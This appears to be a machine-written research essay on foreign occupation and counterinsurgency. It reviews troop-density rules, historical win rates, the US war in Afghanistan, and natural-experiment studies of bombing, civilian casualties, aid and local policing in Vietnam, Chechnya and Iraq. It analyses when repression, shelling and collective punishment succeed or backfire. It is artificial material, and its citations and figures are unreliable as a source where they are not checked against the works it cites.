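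Other researchers count differently. VanderZee (2017), in *Concluding Conquest*, identified 42 occupations that began between 1945 and 2014, of which 29 had ended and 13 continued. Only fourteen of Edelstein's cases, including the four unfinished ones, began in 1945 or later. The political scientist Simon Collard-Wexler counts more than 160 occupations since the early twentieth century, according to his Columbia University profile. START's *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements* describes a newer project that counts violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns, rather than occupations, from the end of the Second World War to 2020. Its researchers study which campaigns can keep going under repression.

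The choice of definition matters because VanderZee includes occupiers that meant to stay, such as Indonesia, which left East Timor after 24 years, and Morocco, which has been in Western Sahara since 1975. Edelstein's rule excludes such occupiers, so his failure rate may not apply to those with the most reason to persist and the least need for anyone's approval.

States also choose which countries to occupy, and it is unclear which way this biases the record. If governments avoid countries where they expect fierce resistance, the record consists mostly of places that looked manageable, and a typical country would be harder to rule than the figures suggest. But the victors of 1945 had little choice about occupying Germany and Japan, and those two occupations went well.

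### Soldiers per thousand inhabitants

The best-known estimate of the force an occupation needs is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which goes back to Quinlivan (1995). *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, like the Brookings estimate for Iraq, bases the size of the force on the population rather than the number of insurgents, because most of the force has to guard people and places. The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. India was using 5.7 soldiers and police per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and Britain used about 20 in Malaya in the 1950s and in Northern Ireland.

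Quinlivan called his examples "suggestive rather than definitive" and thought that having enough troops was necessary for success but could not guarantee it. By 2006 the top of his range had become a conventional minimum, which the US Army and Marine Corps included in their counterinsurgency manual, though they added that the right number depends on the situation.

Iraq had roughly 25 million people in 2003, so the rule called for 500,000 soldiers and police. Kobayashi puts the coalition's actual ratio at the end of major combat at seven per 1,000, or about 175,000. A simple formula shows why the army would have struggled to sustain the larger number. If a fraction *f* of an army is abroad at any time on tours of *t* months, each soldier's time at home between tours is

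*t*(1 − *f*)/*f*

If a fifth of the army is abroad on six-month tours, soldiers get 24 months at home between tours; if a third is abroad, they get 12. Half a million troops in Iraq would have been about half of the US Army, including reserves, so soldiers would have had six months at home for every six there. Quinlivan feared that such schedules would drive experienced soldiers out of the army, and he concluded that some countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise.

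The evidence for a fixed threshold of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants is weak. MIT Center for International Studies' *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (2007) notes that only two of Quinlivan's successes reached it, while the occupiers of Germany, the Indian government in Punjab and the Americans in the Dominican Republic in 1965 restored order with single-digit ratios. France exceeded 20 in Algeria and could not keep order. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army study of earlier operations, also questions the assumptions behind the figure. It proposes a minimum of about 13, counting contractors and local police, and notes that many operations succeeded with fewer.

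Kobayashi finds only a weak relation between the initial number of troops and the rise of an insurgency. The Americans met little resistance in Japan or in Haiti in 1994, though they had fewer soldiers per inhabitant in both countries than in Iraq. In Haiti they had only three per 1,000. He thinks the terms on which the occupation began mattered more. Japan had surrendered and kept its emperor, and Haiti's generals had agreed to step down in return for an amnesty. Where troop numbers and deaths did rise together, it was usually because commanders had asked for reinforcements when violence was already growing, or because both sides were stepping up their efforts before a political event.

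Differences in occupiers' aims can also distort the comparison. In its first three years in Afghanistan, the American-led coalition had few troops and lost 198 of them in combat, fewer than the 318 deaths it suffered in Iraq in the six months after major combat ended. But it had left much of Afghanistan to warlords, who had little reason to fight an occupier that didn't try to govern them. Somalia is a possible exception to Kobayashi's argument. When the United Nations took over from an American-led force there in 1993, it had fewer soldiers and far larger aims. A warlord who had tolerated the American-led force attacked the UN force, though more troops might have deterred him.

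Six cases, three chosen because they were costly and three because they were cheap, cannot establish a general rule. Troop numbers may still matter once fighting starts, even though they are only weakly linked to the outbreak of insurgency. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford 2016) reports that recent studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better results against insurgents.

The makeup of the force also matters. In Malaya in 1952, Britain had 111,000 soldiers and police for a population of 5.5 million, or about 20 per 1,000. About seven of those 20 were soldiers, including those of the local Malay Regiment, the same ratio of soldiers to population as the coalition had in Iraq in 2003. The other 13 were regular police and special constables, whereas the Iraqi police had gone home. By February 2007 the coalition and the Iraqi army and police together came to 18.4 per 1,000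 on the most generous count, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. That was close to the rule, but violence in Baghdad had worsened since the previous summer, and some government forces were taking part in the sectarian killing.

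## What counts and comparisons of counterinsurgency wars show

States usually defeated insurgents before the First World War, but since then they have more often failed. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent afterward, while the share won by other states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. According to *Military Superiority and Victory in Small Wars* (Merom 2003), superior means of destruction "almost always promised victory, continuous domination, or successful pacification" from antiquity until well into the twentieth century.

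These win rates measure something narrower than political control. In the count, a government wins if it destroys the insurgency or ends the war without political concessions. If it grants some of the rebels' demands, the result is a draw, which the win rates include as a failure. Colombia's deal with the M-19 guerrillas, who disarmed and became a political party, counts against the government, even though the government went on ruling the country. The count also leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so rulers who prevented a revolt or ended it early do not appear.

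Guerrilla warfare also remains a hard way to take power. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) find in *Does Warfare Matter?* that governments tend to win irregular civil wars and that rebels do better in conventional ones. Guerrillas have better odds than they had in the nineteenth century, but many get only concessions.

### Avoiding a stronger army

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) found a similar decline in a wider set of conflicts that includes wars between states. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful.

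He explains the results by the two sides' strategies. A *direct* approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an *indirect* one aims to break the enemy's will. For the weaker side, the indirect approach is guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians or putting them in concentration camps. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger one can use its greater power and should win quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the stronger side's attacks, the war drags on, and people in the stronger state lose patience.

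Stronger sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same strategic approach, while weaker sides won 63 percent of those in which the approaches were opposite. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for same-approach wars. They also became more common, as the table shows. The table's win rates come from Arreguín-Toft's later book, as reported in the French Ministry of Defence's reading note *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013).

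| Period | Stronger side won | Sides used opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–late 1990s | 49% | 22% |

The rise in opposite-approach wars, from 6 to 22 percent of the total, is too small to explain most of the decline. If stronger sides had always won 76 percent of same-approach wars and 37 percent of opposite-approach wars, that rise would have lowered their overall win rate by about six percentage points, but the rate fell by 39.

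One coding rule also favours the theory. Arreguín-Toft counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage assessments had cast doubt on the whole campaign. A failing campaign is therefore more likely than a successful one to fall into the category where he expects the stronger side to lose.

He concedes that barbarism can defeat guerrillas, because it destroys the population's ability to shelter and feed them, but he thinks it backfires when the aim is long-term political control. The torture France used to break the insurgents in Algiers in 1957 strengthened opposition to the war in France and resistance in Algeria, and within four years France had given up its claim to the country. His evidence that barbarism backfires comes from after 1945. But in the Caucasus, by his own account, Russian forces cut down the forests that sheltered the Murids,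 shelled their mountain strongholds and ended their resistance by 1859. Russia then kept the territory.

### Armies that lost touch with the population

Lyall and Wilson think the decline is mainly due to how modern armies supply themselves. Nineteenth-century armies bought, requisitioned or looted most of their food and fodder where they were fighting. Their soldiers dealt constantly with villagers and learned the local languages and feuds, and who might work for them. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home. It needs more people to run and repair machines and has fewer infantry, many of whom stay on large bases. Its soldiers therefore learn fewer of the names they need to punish selectively.

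To test this, they sorted armies after 1917 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. After allowing for the state's power, type of government, outside aid to the rebels and other factors, the most mechanised group had a 50 percent lower chance of victory than the least mechanised. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 89 percent. More mechanised armies did worse even within the same decade, so the result does not simply reflect other changes over time. States with more military and economic power were more likely to win before 1918, but that power had no significant link to victory afterwards.

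The same pattern appears with helicopters. After 1945, states that used more than 25 of them won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. This evidence is less convincing because states may well have sent helicopters to wars that were already going badly.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles for 20,000 soldiers and patrolled mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers and patrolled mostly from inside them. By January 2004 Iraqis were giving the 101st about 370 tips a week. The 101st arrested 11 people a day, while the 4th arrested 33, many of them innocent. The 101st faced about five attacks a day. American divisions in Iraq faced about 25 on average, and the 4th had the highest known rate. The 101st was attacked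 less than the 4th even though it had fewer soldiers per inhabitant.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, so the division might have met more resistance however it patrolled. The difference in equipment is also not clear-cut, because both divisions fall at the most mechanised end of the scale that the article uses for whole armies, and the 101st had more helicopters, 161 against 96. Much of the contrast lay in what commanders told their soldiers to do, which suggests that an army can keep its machines and still learn about the population if it sends enough people out on foot.

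Sending soldiers out on foot is dangerous. The 101st lost 84 soldiers during its tour and the 4th lost 34. Armoured vehicles protected soldiers from ambushes, but also kept them from talking to people who might have told them who was planning the attacks.

### Stakes, democracy, nationalism and outside help

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation in 1975. He argued that only the weak side fights for survival, so the strong side's public or rival politicians eventually force it to stop. His main example was the American defeat in Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft raises three objections. Powerful states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa and the United States did in Vietnam. Mack's argument also does not explain why some unequal wars end before anyone can tire of them. Finally, if unequal power produces unequal resolve, strong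 states should have lost at a constant rate since 1800, but the rate has changed.

The last objection is the most serious, but a modified version of Mack's argument could still be right. The stakes may have changed even where the balance of power did not, for instance if colonies became less valuable to the states that held them. Arreguín-Toft accepts that political pressure at home drove the United States out of Vietnam. He disagrees with Mack about when such pressure becomes decisive, arguing that it does so when victory takes longer than people expected.

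Merom argues that democracies are weak at counterinsurgency because educated middle-class voters will accept neither the casualties nor the brutality that defeating an insurgency takes, whereas an autocrat can ignore such objections. His cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. Lyall (2010) points out in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* that most research of this kind looks only at democracies, so it cannot show that autocracies do better. It also fails to separate the effect of democracy from other features of the wars that democracies fight. Lyall compared democracies with autocracies in similar situations and found no sign that democracies were more likely to lose.

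Other counts give mixed results on whether democracies do worse in these wars. Zhukov examines almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and finds that democracies are more likely to succeed, though the strength of the result depends on how strictly he defines success. Lyall and Wilson find a small disadvantage for more democratic governments after 1945, but none for stable democracies as a group. Public opinion probably helped end the three wars that Merom studies, but autocracies have lost such wars too, so a government that could ignore its voters might still lose.

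Nationalism is a better-supported explanation. In Lyall and Wilson's data, foreign occupiers had no significant disadvantage before 1918. After that, their chance of winning was 59 percent lower than that of other states, other things being equal. The timing fits the spread of mass literacy and national movements. The disadvantage also partly fits Mack's argument, since occupiers can go home, unlike most governments fighting on their own territory. But nineteenth-century occupiers could go home too, so this does not explain why the disadvantage appeared only after 1918.

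Outside help for the rebels had the largest effect in the same analysis. When insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border, the state's chance of winning was 87 percent lower than when they had neither. Military superiority inside a country matters much less if the enemy can rest, train and rearm in a neighboring country.

### What successful governments did

*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (RAND, 2010) compares 30 recent insurgencies. Its successor, *Paths to Victory* (2013), covers all 71 that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010, and looks for practices that winners shared. Its main analysis uses 59 of them, excluding one war with an unclear outcome and eleven in which RAND's researchers judged that the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the result. The exclusions remove Algeria, Indochina and Palestine but keep Britain's victory in Malaya, so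 the remaining cases probably make foreign rule look easier than it was.

Governments won 28 of the 59 wars. They lost 23 of the 33 in which they combined escalating repression with collective punishment, but only eight of the other 26. The reported success rate was 32 percent for the 44 governments that concentrated on killing and capturing insurgents, and 73 percent for the 15 that gave at least equal attention to people's reasons for rebelling. Those rates work out to 25 wins, three fewer than in the study's table of outcomes, so the exact size of the gap between the two groups is uncertain.

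Every winning government did three things, and no losing government did all of them:

- It cut the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places of refuge.
- Its leaders and troops were committed to winning, and did not treat the war as a source of income or run from battle.
- It adapted when the insurgents changed their methods.

Popular support mattered less than the insurgents' supplies. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the flow of supplies but the population still supported the insurgents. They lost all three wars in which most people backed the government but supplies kept reaching the insurgents. The finding that governments can defeat rebels whom people prefer supports theories of coercion, although the poor record of collective punishment does not.

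The study also scores each war on 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. Every government with more good practices than bad won, and every government with more bad than good lost. This perfect fit is suspicious, because the researchers knew how each war had ended. Some of the good practices, such as expanding secure areas and making people feel safe there, are also nearly the same as winning, so the scorecard is better at describing past victories than at predicting who will win.

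Successful campaigns also took a long time, with a median of 11 years. Even after a government's good practices outnumbered its bad ones, it typically needed almost six more years to win.

Studies disagree on whether foreign troops help a government defeat an insurgency. RAND finds that governments with military help from a major power won almost as often as those without it. *Three's Company* (Vernetti 2009), a US Army monograph on 141 conflicts, finds that such help lowered the government's chances. Its simple comparisons cannot exclude the possibility that foreign powers mostly intervened when the government was already losing. Under either finding, the foreign power still depends on the government it is helping. No government in the RAND study won if its own leaders were not committed, however professional the foreign troops were.

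Hazelton, in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), denies that better government wins these wars. She re-examines five victories that others often credit to reform: Malaya, Greece, the Philippines against the Huk rebels, Oman in Dhofar, and El Salvador. In her account, success has three parts:

1. The government makes fairly cheap deals with rival elites, such as warlords or traditional leaders, who provide fighters and information.
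2. It uses force to stop food and other resources from reaching the insurgents, often by controlling where civilians live and what they can do.
3. It attacks the insurgents directly until they can no longer fight or no longer want to.

Elections, land reform and honest courts play little part. Hazelton thinks client governments resist such reforms because the reforms would take power and wealth from the people whose support keeps the government in office. A foreign patron cannot easily insist on them, because it can no longer credibly threaten to leave once it has committed itself to the client's survival.

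All five of Hazelton's cases are victories, so they cannot show how often the same methods fail. The RAND figures suggest that harsh methods fail often, as do two examples in *Is Counterinsurgency Politically Possible?* (Connor 2024). Soviet troops massacred civilians in Afghanistan and lost, and Sudan's repression of its south ended in a vote of 99 percent for independence. Hazelton can answer that she never said force was enough without deals with local elites. Connor largely agrees with her on this, and explains Russia's success in Chechnya by the combination of force and such deals.

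Hazelton and RAND agree that a government must cut off the insurgents' resources and that it can do so without being popular. They disagree only over whether reform also helps. RAND has many more cases, but its researchers had to reduce each to a set of yes-or-no judgements, while Hazelton can follow the order of events in a few. For example, if the government cut off the guerrillas' food before it carried out any reforms, reform is a poor explanation of why they weakened.

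Success in her sense means that the government stays in power and the insurgents become irrelevant, even if the government does not do what the foreign power wants. The United States spent more than $4 billion over twelve years to keep El Salvador's government in power, but had limited influence over how that government behaved.

### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda and remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks. According to a summary of Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book, his theory explains how the United States won in a few months where the Soviet Union had lost after a decade. A dataset ending in 2002 would have listed the war as a victory for the stronger side.

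American aims then grew. The United States and its allies tried to build an elected central government, a national army and police force, schools, roads and courts, and to suppress the opium trade. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011. The United States spent roughly $145 billion on reconstruction over the two decades, and almost 2,500 American service members died. The coalition completely controlled the air and had drones and large files of biometric data.

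With that support, the Afghan government kept Kabul and the other large cities, apart from brief losses such as Kunduz in 2015, but it never controlled the countryside as firmly. In late 2018 the American military rated only a little over half the country's districts as under government control or influence.

Connor gives several reasons for the failure. The Taliban could retreat to Pakistan. The country had few roads, so troops had to move through narrow valleys, where the Taliban ambushed them and planted cheap homemade bombs. Many Afghans distrusted a corrupt government that favoured some tribes over others. When British forces tried to compensate farmers for destroyed poppies, local officials stole the money. He also argues that the Americans wasted the strength of the Northern Alliance, the Afghan coalition that had helped them defeat the Taliban in 2001. They merged its fighters into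 a new national army, which never inspired the loyalty those men had felt towards their own leaders.

These conditions had existed for years, so they do not explain why the government fell in August 2021. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. In 2021 the United States withdrew its troops and aircraft, along with the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force. Many garrisons then surrendered by negotiation. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. Afghan officers who expected the government to fall had little reason to die for it, and each surrender gave other officers more reason to expect its fall.

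The government that the Soviet Union left behind in Afghanistan was also unpopular, but it survived from the Soviet withdrawal in 1989 until 1992, with Soviet money and weapons for most of that time. Unpopularity alone therefore does not explain why the American-backed government collapsed so quickly in 2021, and the way the Americans left also mattered.

The United States showed more patience in Afghanistan than most winners need. Supporters of Mack's argument would say that it lacked will, because nobody had beaten its army. In its last years there, a few thousand soldiers with air power had kept the Taliban out of the cities, and it could have paid for such a force for much longer. But it had already stayed for twenty years, nearly twice the length of the median successful campaign in the RAND study, without producing an Afghan state that could survive without it. The Soviet Union, which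 had fewer scruples, had not produced one either.

The United States could hold the cities and chose to stop, but it could not make the government strong enough to hold them alone. Greater American resolve would have postponed the collapse, perhaps for decades, though there is little sign that it would have ended the need for American forces.

Technology could affect each of these limits differently. Machines that made a garrison less expensive and reduced its casualties would let an outside power stay longer, even if it learned nothing new about the population. Iraq suggests that such machines can also make the job harder, if soldiers use them to keep their distance from the people they are policing and so learn less about them. A system that gathered reliable information without exposing soldiers to danger would avoid this problem. But it would not have given Afghan officers a reason to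 fight after the Americans left. An outside power would still have to find local forces with such a reason, or do without local forces.

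## Natural experiments on bombing, aid and local policing

Comparisons of whole wars cannot easily separate the effect of a method from a commander's reasons for using it. In late 1969, American aircraft bombed South Vietnamese hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, according to *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011). Bombing would therefore be correlated with insurgent control even if it had no effect. A natural experiment avoids this problem because something close to chance, rather than a commander's judgement, determines where the method is used. Outcomes in the other places then indicate roughly what would have happened without it. Researchers who cannot find a natural experiment often compare pairs of similar places, which is weaker because the places may differ in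 unrecorded ways.

### Rounding and air strikes in Vietnam

The American military graded each South Vietnamese hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), using a computer that combined the answers to 169 questions about it. The computer rounded its partial scores to whole numbers before combining them, so 4.49 counted as 4 and 4.51 as 5. Two nearly identical hamlets could therefore get different grades. Planners saw only the final grade, which was one factor they considered when choosing targets for air strikes.

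Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared about 12,000 hamlets just above or just below one of these cutoffs. Over the next three months, the share of months with an air or artillery strike near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher just below a cutoff than just above it, against an average of 28 percent. The two groups had suffered equally before the grading. Grades that the computer produced in 1969 but nobody circulated had no effect on later strikes. Ground troops, naval attacks and aid teams did not follow the grades, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the strikes.

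Dell and Querubin sorted hamlets into a more secure and a less secure group. Their estimates imply that falling just below a cutoff lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure group by about 3.6 percentage points. Falling below it also raised the share of months with strikes by 5.4 points, so each additional percentage point of months with strikes lowered the chance by about 0.67 points (3.6 ÷ 5.4). Going from no strikes to strikes in 28 percent of months therefore lowers the chance by about 19 points (0.67 × 28). The margin of error is wide, from about 5 to 32 points.

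The table gives their estimates for the whole period up to the American withdrawal in January 1973. The last column compares a hamlet that had an average amount of bombing with one that had none.

| Outcome | Average | Change with average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
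| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads consisted of village residents, so their increase did not come only from outside fighters moving in. If seeing a ruined village frightened people into obedience, neighbouring villages should have become safer, but they did not. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them more easily, but Dell and Querubin found little sign that it did. The fall in tax collection bears most directly on political control, because it shows that the government was losing control of everyday life as well as security.

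These results apply to strikes that happened because of a hamlet's grade, not to strikes on valuable targets that planners had good intelligence about and would have bombed whatever the grade. The bombing was also inaccurate. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The study therefore provides little evidence about precise strikes on people whose location is known.

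Kocher and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from data on more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. Of the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed that month. But the air force may have bombed hamlets where the government was already in trouble, so Kocher and colleagues used each hamlet's control ratings in July and August to predict bombing in September. They then related the predicted bombing to control in December, holding the September rating constant.

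This works only if the earlier ratings had no other connection with control in December. Dell and Querubin doubt that with good reason, since a hamlet the Viet Cong had held all summer may have been harder to win back than one they took in September, whether or not anyone bombed it. The rounding cutoffs are better evidence. The two studies cover the same war and rely on the same rating system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

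### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite in Chechnya, a region of the Russian Caucasus where insurgents were fighting Moscow. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near settlements between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. About 71 percent of the shelling came from a base at Shali, where gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random intervals to make movement dangerous for rebels. The rest came from Khankala, where soldiers mostly fired by accident or while drunk.

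Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that escaped shelling at the time, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51

Attacks fell by 24 percent from the original average of 2.11. Over all 159 strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a margin of error from 28 to 136. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had apparently not just moved there.

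*The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency*, a 2009 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, expresses doubt that this kind of harassing fire is really random. Lyall showed that the strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week, and that a village's size, altitude and poverty predicted them only slightly better than chance. He still worried that Russian commanders knew things about particular villages that he did not, so he also matched villages on recent insurgent attacks and Russian search operations. He accepts that this matching takes his study outside the strict definition of a natural experiment.

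Lyall's 90-day window is a more serious problem, because it would miss revenge that came later. *Random or Retributive?* (2016), which draws on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, argues that rebels responded to random violence by striking back in the same area, at least six months later. In its account, when the Russians meant the violence as punishment, the rebels waited at least nine months and attacked somewhere else, so that the Russians would not punish their home village again.

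Lyall checked whether retaliation was delayed and found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks, and became steadily less likely after that. But many of those early attacks may have had nothing to do with the shelling, so this does not rule out a later wave of revenge. Village testimony is also limited, as Lyall points out in similar work elsewhere, because researchers hear from people who took up arms after an attack but seldom from those who considered it and stayed home. Both accounts agree that shelling reduced attacks in the short run, but nobody has shown how many it caused later.

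### Why the two wars gave different results

Kocher and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Lyall's partly because they measured control and he measured attacks. A village may have no attacks because the government holds it securely, or because the rebels rule it unopposed and have nobody to attack. This is a good reason for caution about the Chechen figures, but the difference in measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin also counted attacks and found that bombing increased them.

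The length of the studies does not fully explain the difference either. Bombing made Vietnamese hamlets less secure within three months, about as long as the period Lyall studied. He may have seen no revenge in Chechnya because it came later, but that does not explain why the Vietnamese reacted sooner.

The way the rebels were organised is probably a better explanation. In the deterrence model, random shelling gives an individual no reason to stay quiet, so it can work only if villagers act together to restrain the rebels or drive them out. American leaflets told Vietnamese peasants to do this, warning that a village that sheltered the Viet Cong could expect "death from the sky". But the Viet Cong belonged to a party hierarchy with support from North Vietnam, and unarmed farmers could hardly drive them out. Chechen rebels mostly operated in small groups based in their own villages, where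 relatives and neighbours had more influence over them. Lyall expects rebels to be most likely to give way when they depend on local people and have no outside support.

This explanation fits the finding, from counts of wars, that foreign aid greatly improves insurgents' chances. But it rests on only two cases, which also differed in other ways. American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, while many of the Chechen villages were bombarded only once.

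### Civilian deaths and tips

Civilian deaths can also affect how much information a population gives an occupier. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 using records with precise locations. Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The fall did not occur in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was strongest. Their 2010 draft reports that the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in religiously mixed and highly urban districts.

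Heavy fighting kills bystanders and tends to lead to more fighting, so the link could be misleading. The *Online Supporting Evidence* for the article reports that the results hold after allowing for earlier trends in attacks, and when Baghdad is excluded.

One proposed explanation is that people share less information with the side that has hurt them. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2016) tested this with declassified records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq. Tips decreased after government forces accidentally killed civilians and increased after insurgents killed them. The published article relies on the randomness of where bullets and fragments land within a given fight. Kalyvas argued that how much people inform depends on who controls the territory. The Iraqi evidence suggests that it also responds within weeks to how soldiers behave, even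 where control has not changed. But if the effect is gone within a month, soldiers have to keep behaving well, and their good behaviour may do little to change how much people tell the occupier in the long run.

According to Dell and Querubin's summary of the companion study, reactions lasted longer in Afghanistan, from six weeks to six months. RFE/RL reported Shapiro's estimate that an average-sized district would have one fewer attack over the next six weeks if foreign forces avoided two incidents that harmed civilians.

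People in Afghanistan also judged the Taliban and the NATO-led foreign force differently. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai reported a survey experiment in 204 villages in the country's mainly Pashtun south and east. Asking people directly whether they supported the Taliban was unsafe, so interviewers asked for their opinions on policies. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the Taliban backed a policy, told others that the foreign force did, and named no backer to the rest. The researchers measured support for the Taliban by how much more people liked a policy when told that the Taliban backed it than when no backer was named.

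Respondents harmed by foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Those harmed by the Taliban did not become more favourable to the foreigners. The interviewers randomised the wording of the questions but not the harm, so people who reported mistreatment by foreigners may have disliked them beforehand.

In the Sunni areas of Iraq and the Pashtun areas of Afghanistan, the insurgents came from the local population. In such places, an occupier is harmed by its own mistakes but gains little from the enemy's. Elsewhere in Iraq, insurgents' mistakes hurt them too. This pattern is close to what theories of nationalism predict, although the dividing line in Iraq ran more between religious communities than between Iraqis and foreigners.

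### Aid

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter argued in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011) that aid may encourage residents to inform on insurgents. On their account, residents with a working clinic or water supply are more willing to report insurgents because they could lose these services if the insurgents stay. They compared changes in reconstruction spending with changes in violence in the same Iraqi districts. More spending, mainly on small projects that American commanders chose and paid for locally, was associated with less violence.

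The money was not allocated at random, and commanders may have spent more in places they expected to become calmer. The relationship was stronger after the summer of 2007, when more American troops were patrolling among the population. Small projects may therefore reduce violence only where soldiers are close enough to protect people who inform.

Later studies support this limit. Dell and Querubin cite a randomised experiment on Afghanistan's largest development programme, in which Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov found that the programme improved security and attitudes towards the government only in regions that were already fairly secure. Aid seems to help a government more in keeping areas it already controls than in winning new ones.

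Aid can also provoke attacks. In the Philippines, a large development programme accepted only municipalities below a fixed poverty cutoff. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston compared municipalities just above and below it. Those that just qualified suffered many more casualties, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. The insurgents apparently expected the programme to reduce their support. This is indirect evidence that aid can work, but it also means that a government may have to defend a project before anyone benefits. The type of aid also matters. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that American food aid, which armed groups can steal, increases conflict.

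### Who does the policing

Chechnya also provides evidence on whether it matters who enforces the rules. In a *sweep*, soldiers surrounded a village and checked people's identities to find rebels. They often also robbed, tortured or killed people. The soldiers were sometimes Russians and sometimes Chechens fighting for Moscow, including units of the Kadyrov family, which later governed the region. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall compared similar villages after each kind of sweep. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent after Chechen sweeps relative to Russian ones.

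Lyall thinks the main reason is that Chechen soldiers knew more people. They could find out who belonged to the insurgency and make believable threats against families that refused to cooperate. Some had been rebels themselves. In the deterrence model, such units punish more of the guilty and fewer bystanders. The Chechen soldiers were often feared, so their advantage had little to do with winning people's affection.

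Commanders decided which units swept which villages, and they may have sent Chechens where they expected them to do well. Lyall's matching adjusts only for differences he could measure. If the result is right, though, it helps explain why outside powers go to so much trouble to recruit local police.

Foreign soldiers can learn some of what local police know by living among the population. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets near the boundary between two military regions in South Vietnam. The US Marines, who operated north of the boundary, placed small units in villages, where they worked with local militias and built schools and roads. The US Army relied on firepower and large search-and-destroy raids to the south. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer attacks and a smaller Viet Cong presence, and their residents thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government.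 Earlier attacks, geography and the soldiers' test scores were similar on both sides. Dell and Querubin cannot rule out that other differences between the two services explain the results, or tell which part of the Marines' approach mattered.

The studies agree more on the value of local knowledge than on the effects of indiscriminate force. Chechen units did better than Russian ones, Marines stationed in villages did better than an army that relied on raids, and Iraqis gave fewer tips to forces that had killed their neighbours. The evidence on indiscriminate force is mixed, and the case where it seemed to work covers only the three months after each strike.

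None of these studies measures political control over decades. Most count attacks for a few weeks or months. Dell and Querubin's figures on taxes and schools come closest, but cover only about three years. Comparing places also cancels out anything that affects them all equally. Kocher and colleagues note that most South Vietnamese hamlets had moved into government control by 1971, even though bombing had made this harder. Four years later the North Vietnamese army conquered South Vietnam. Comparing hamlets could not have predicted this, because every hamlet on the government's side depended on the same American support.

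## Empires and wartime occupiers that ruled through local intermediaries

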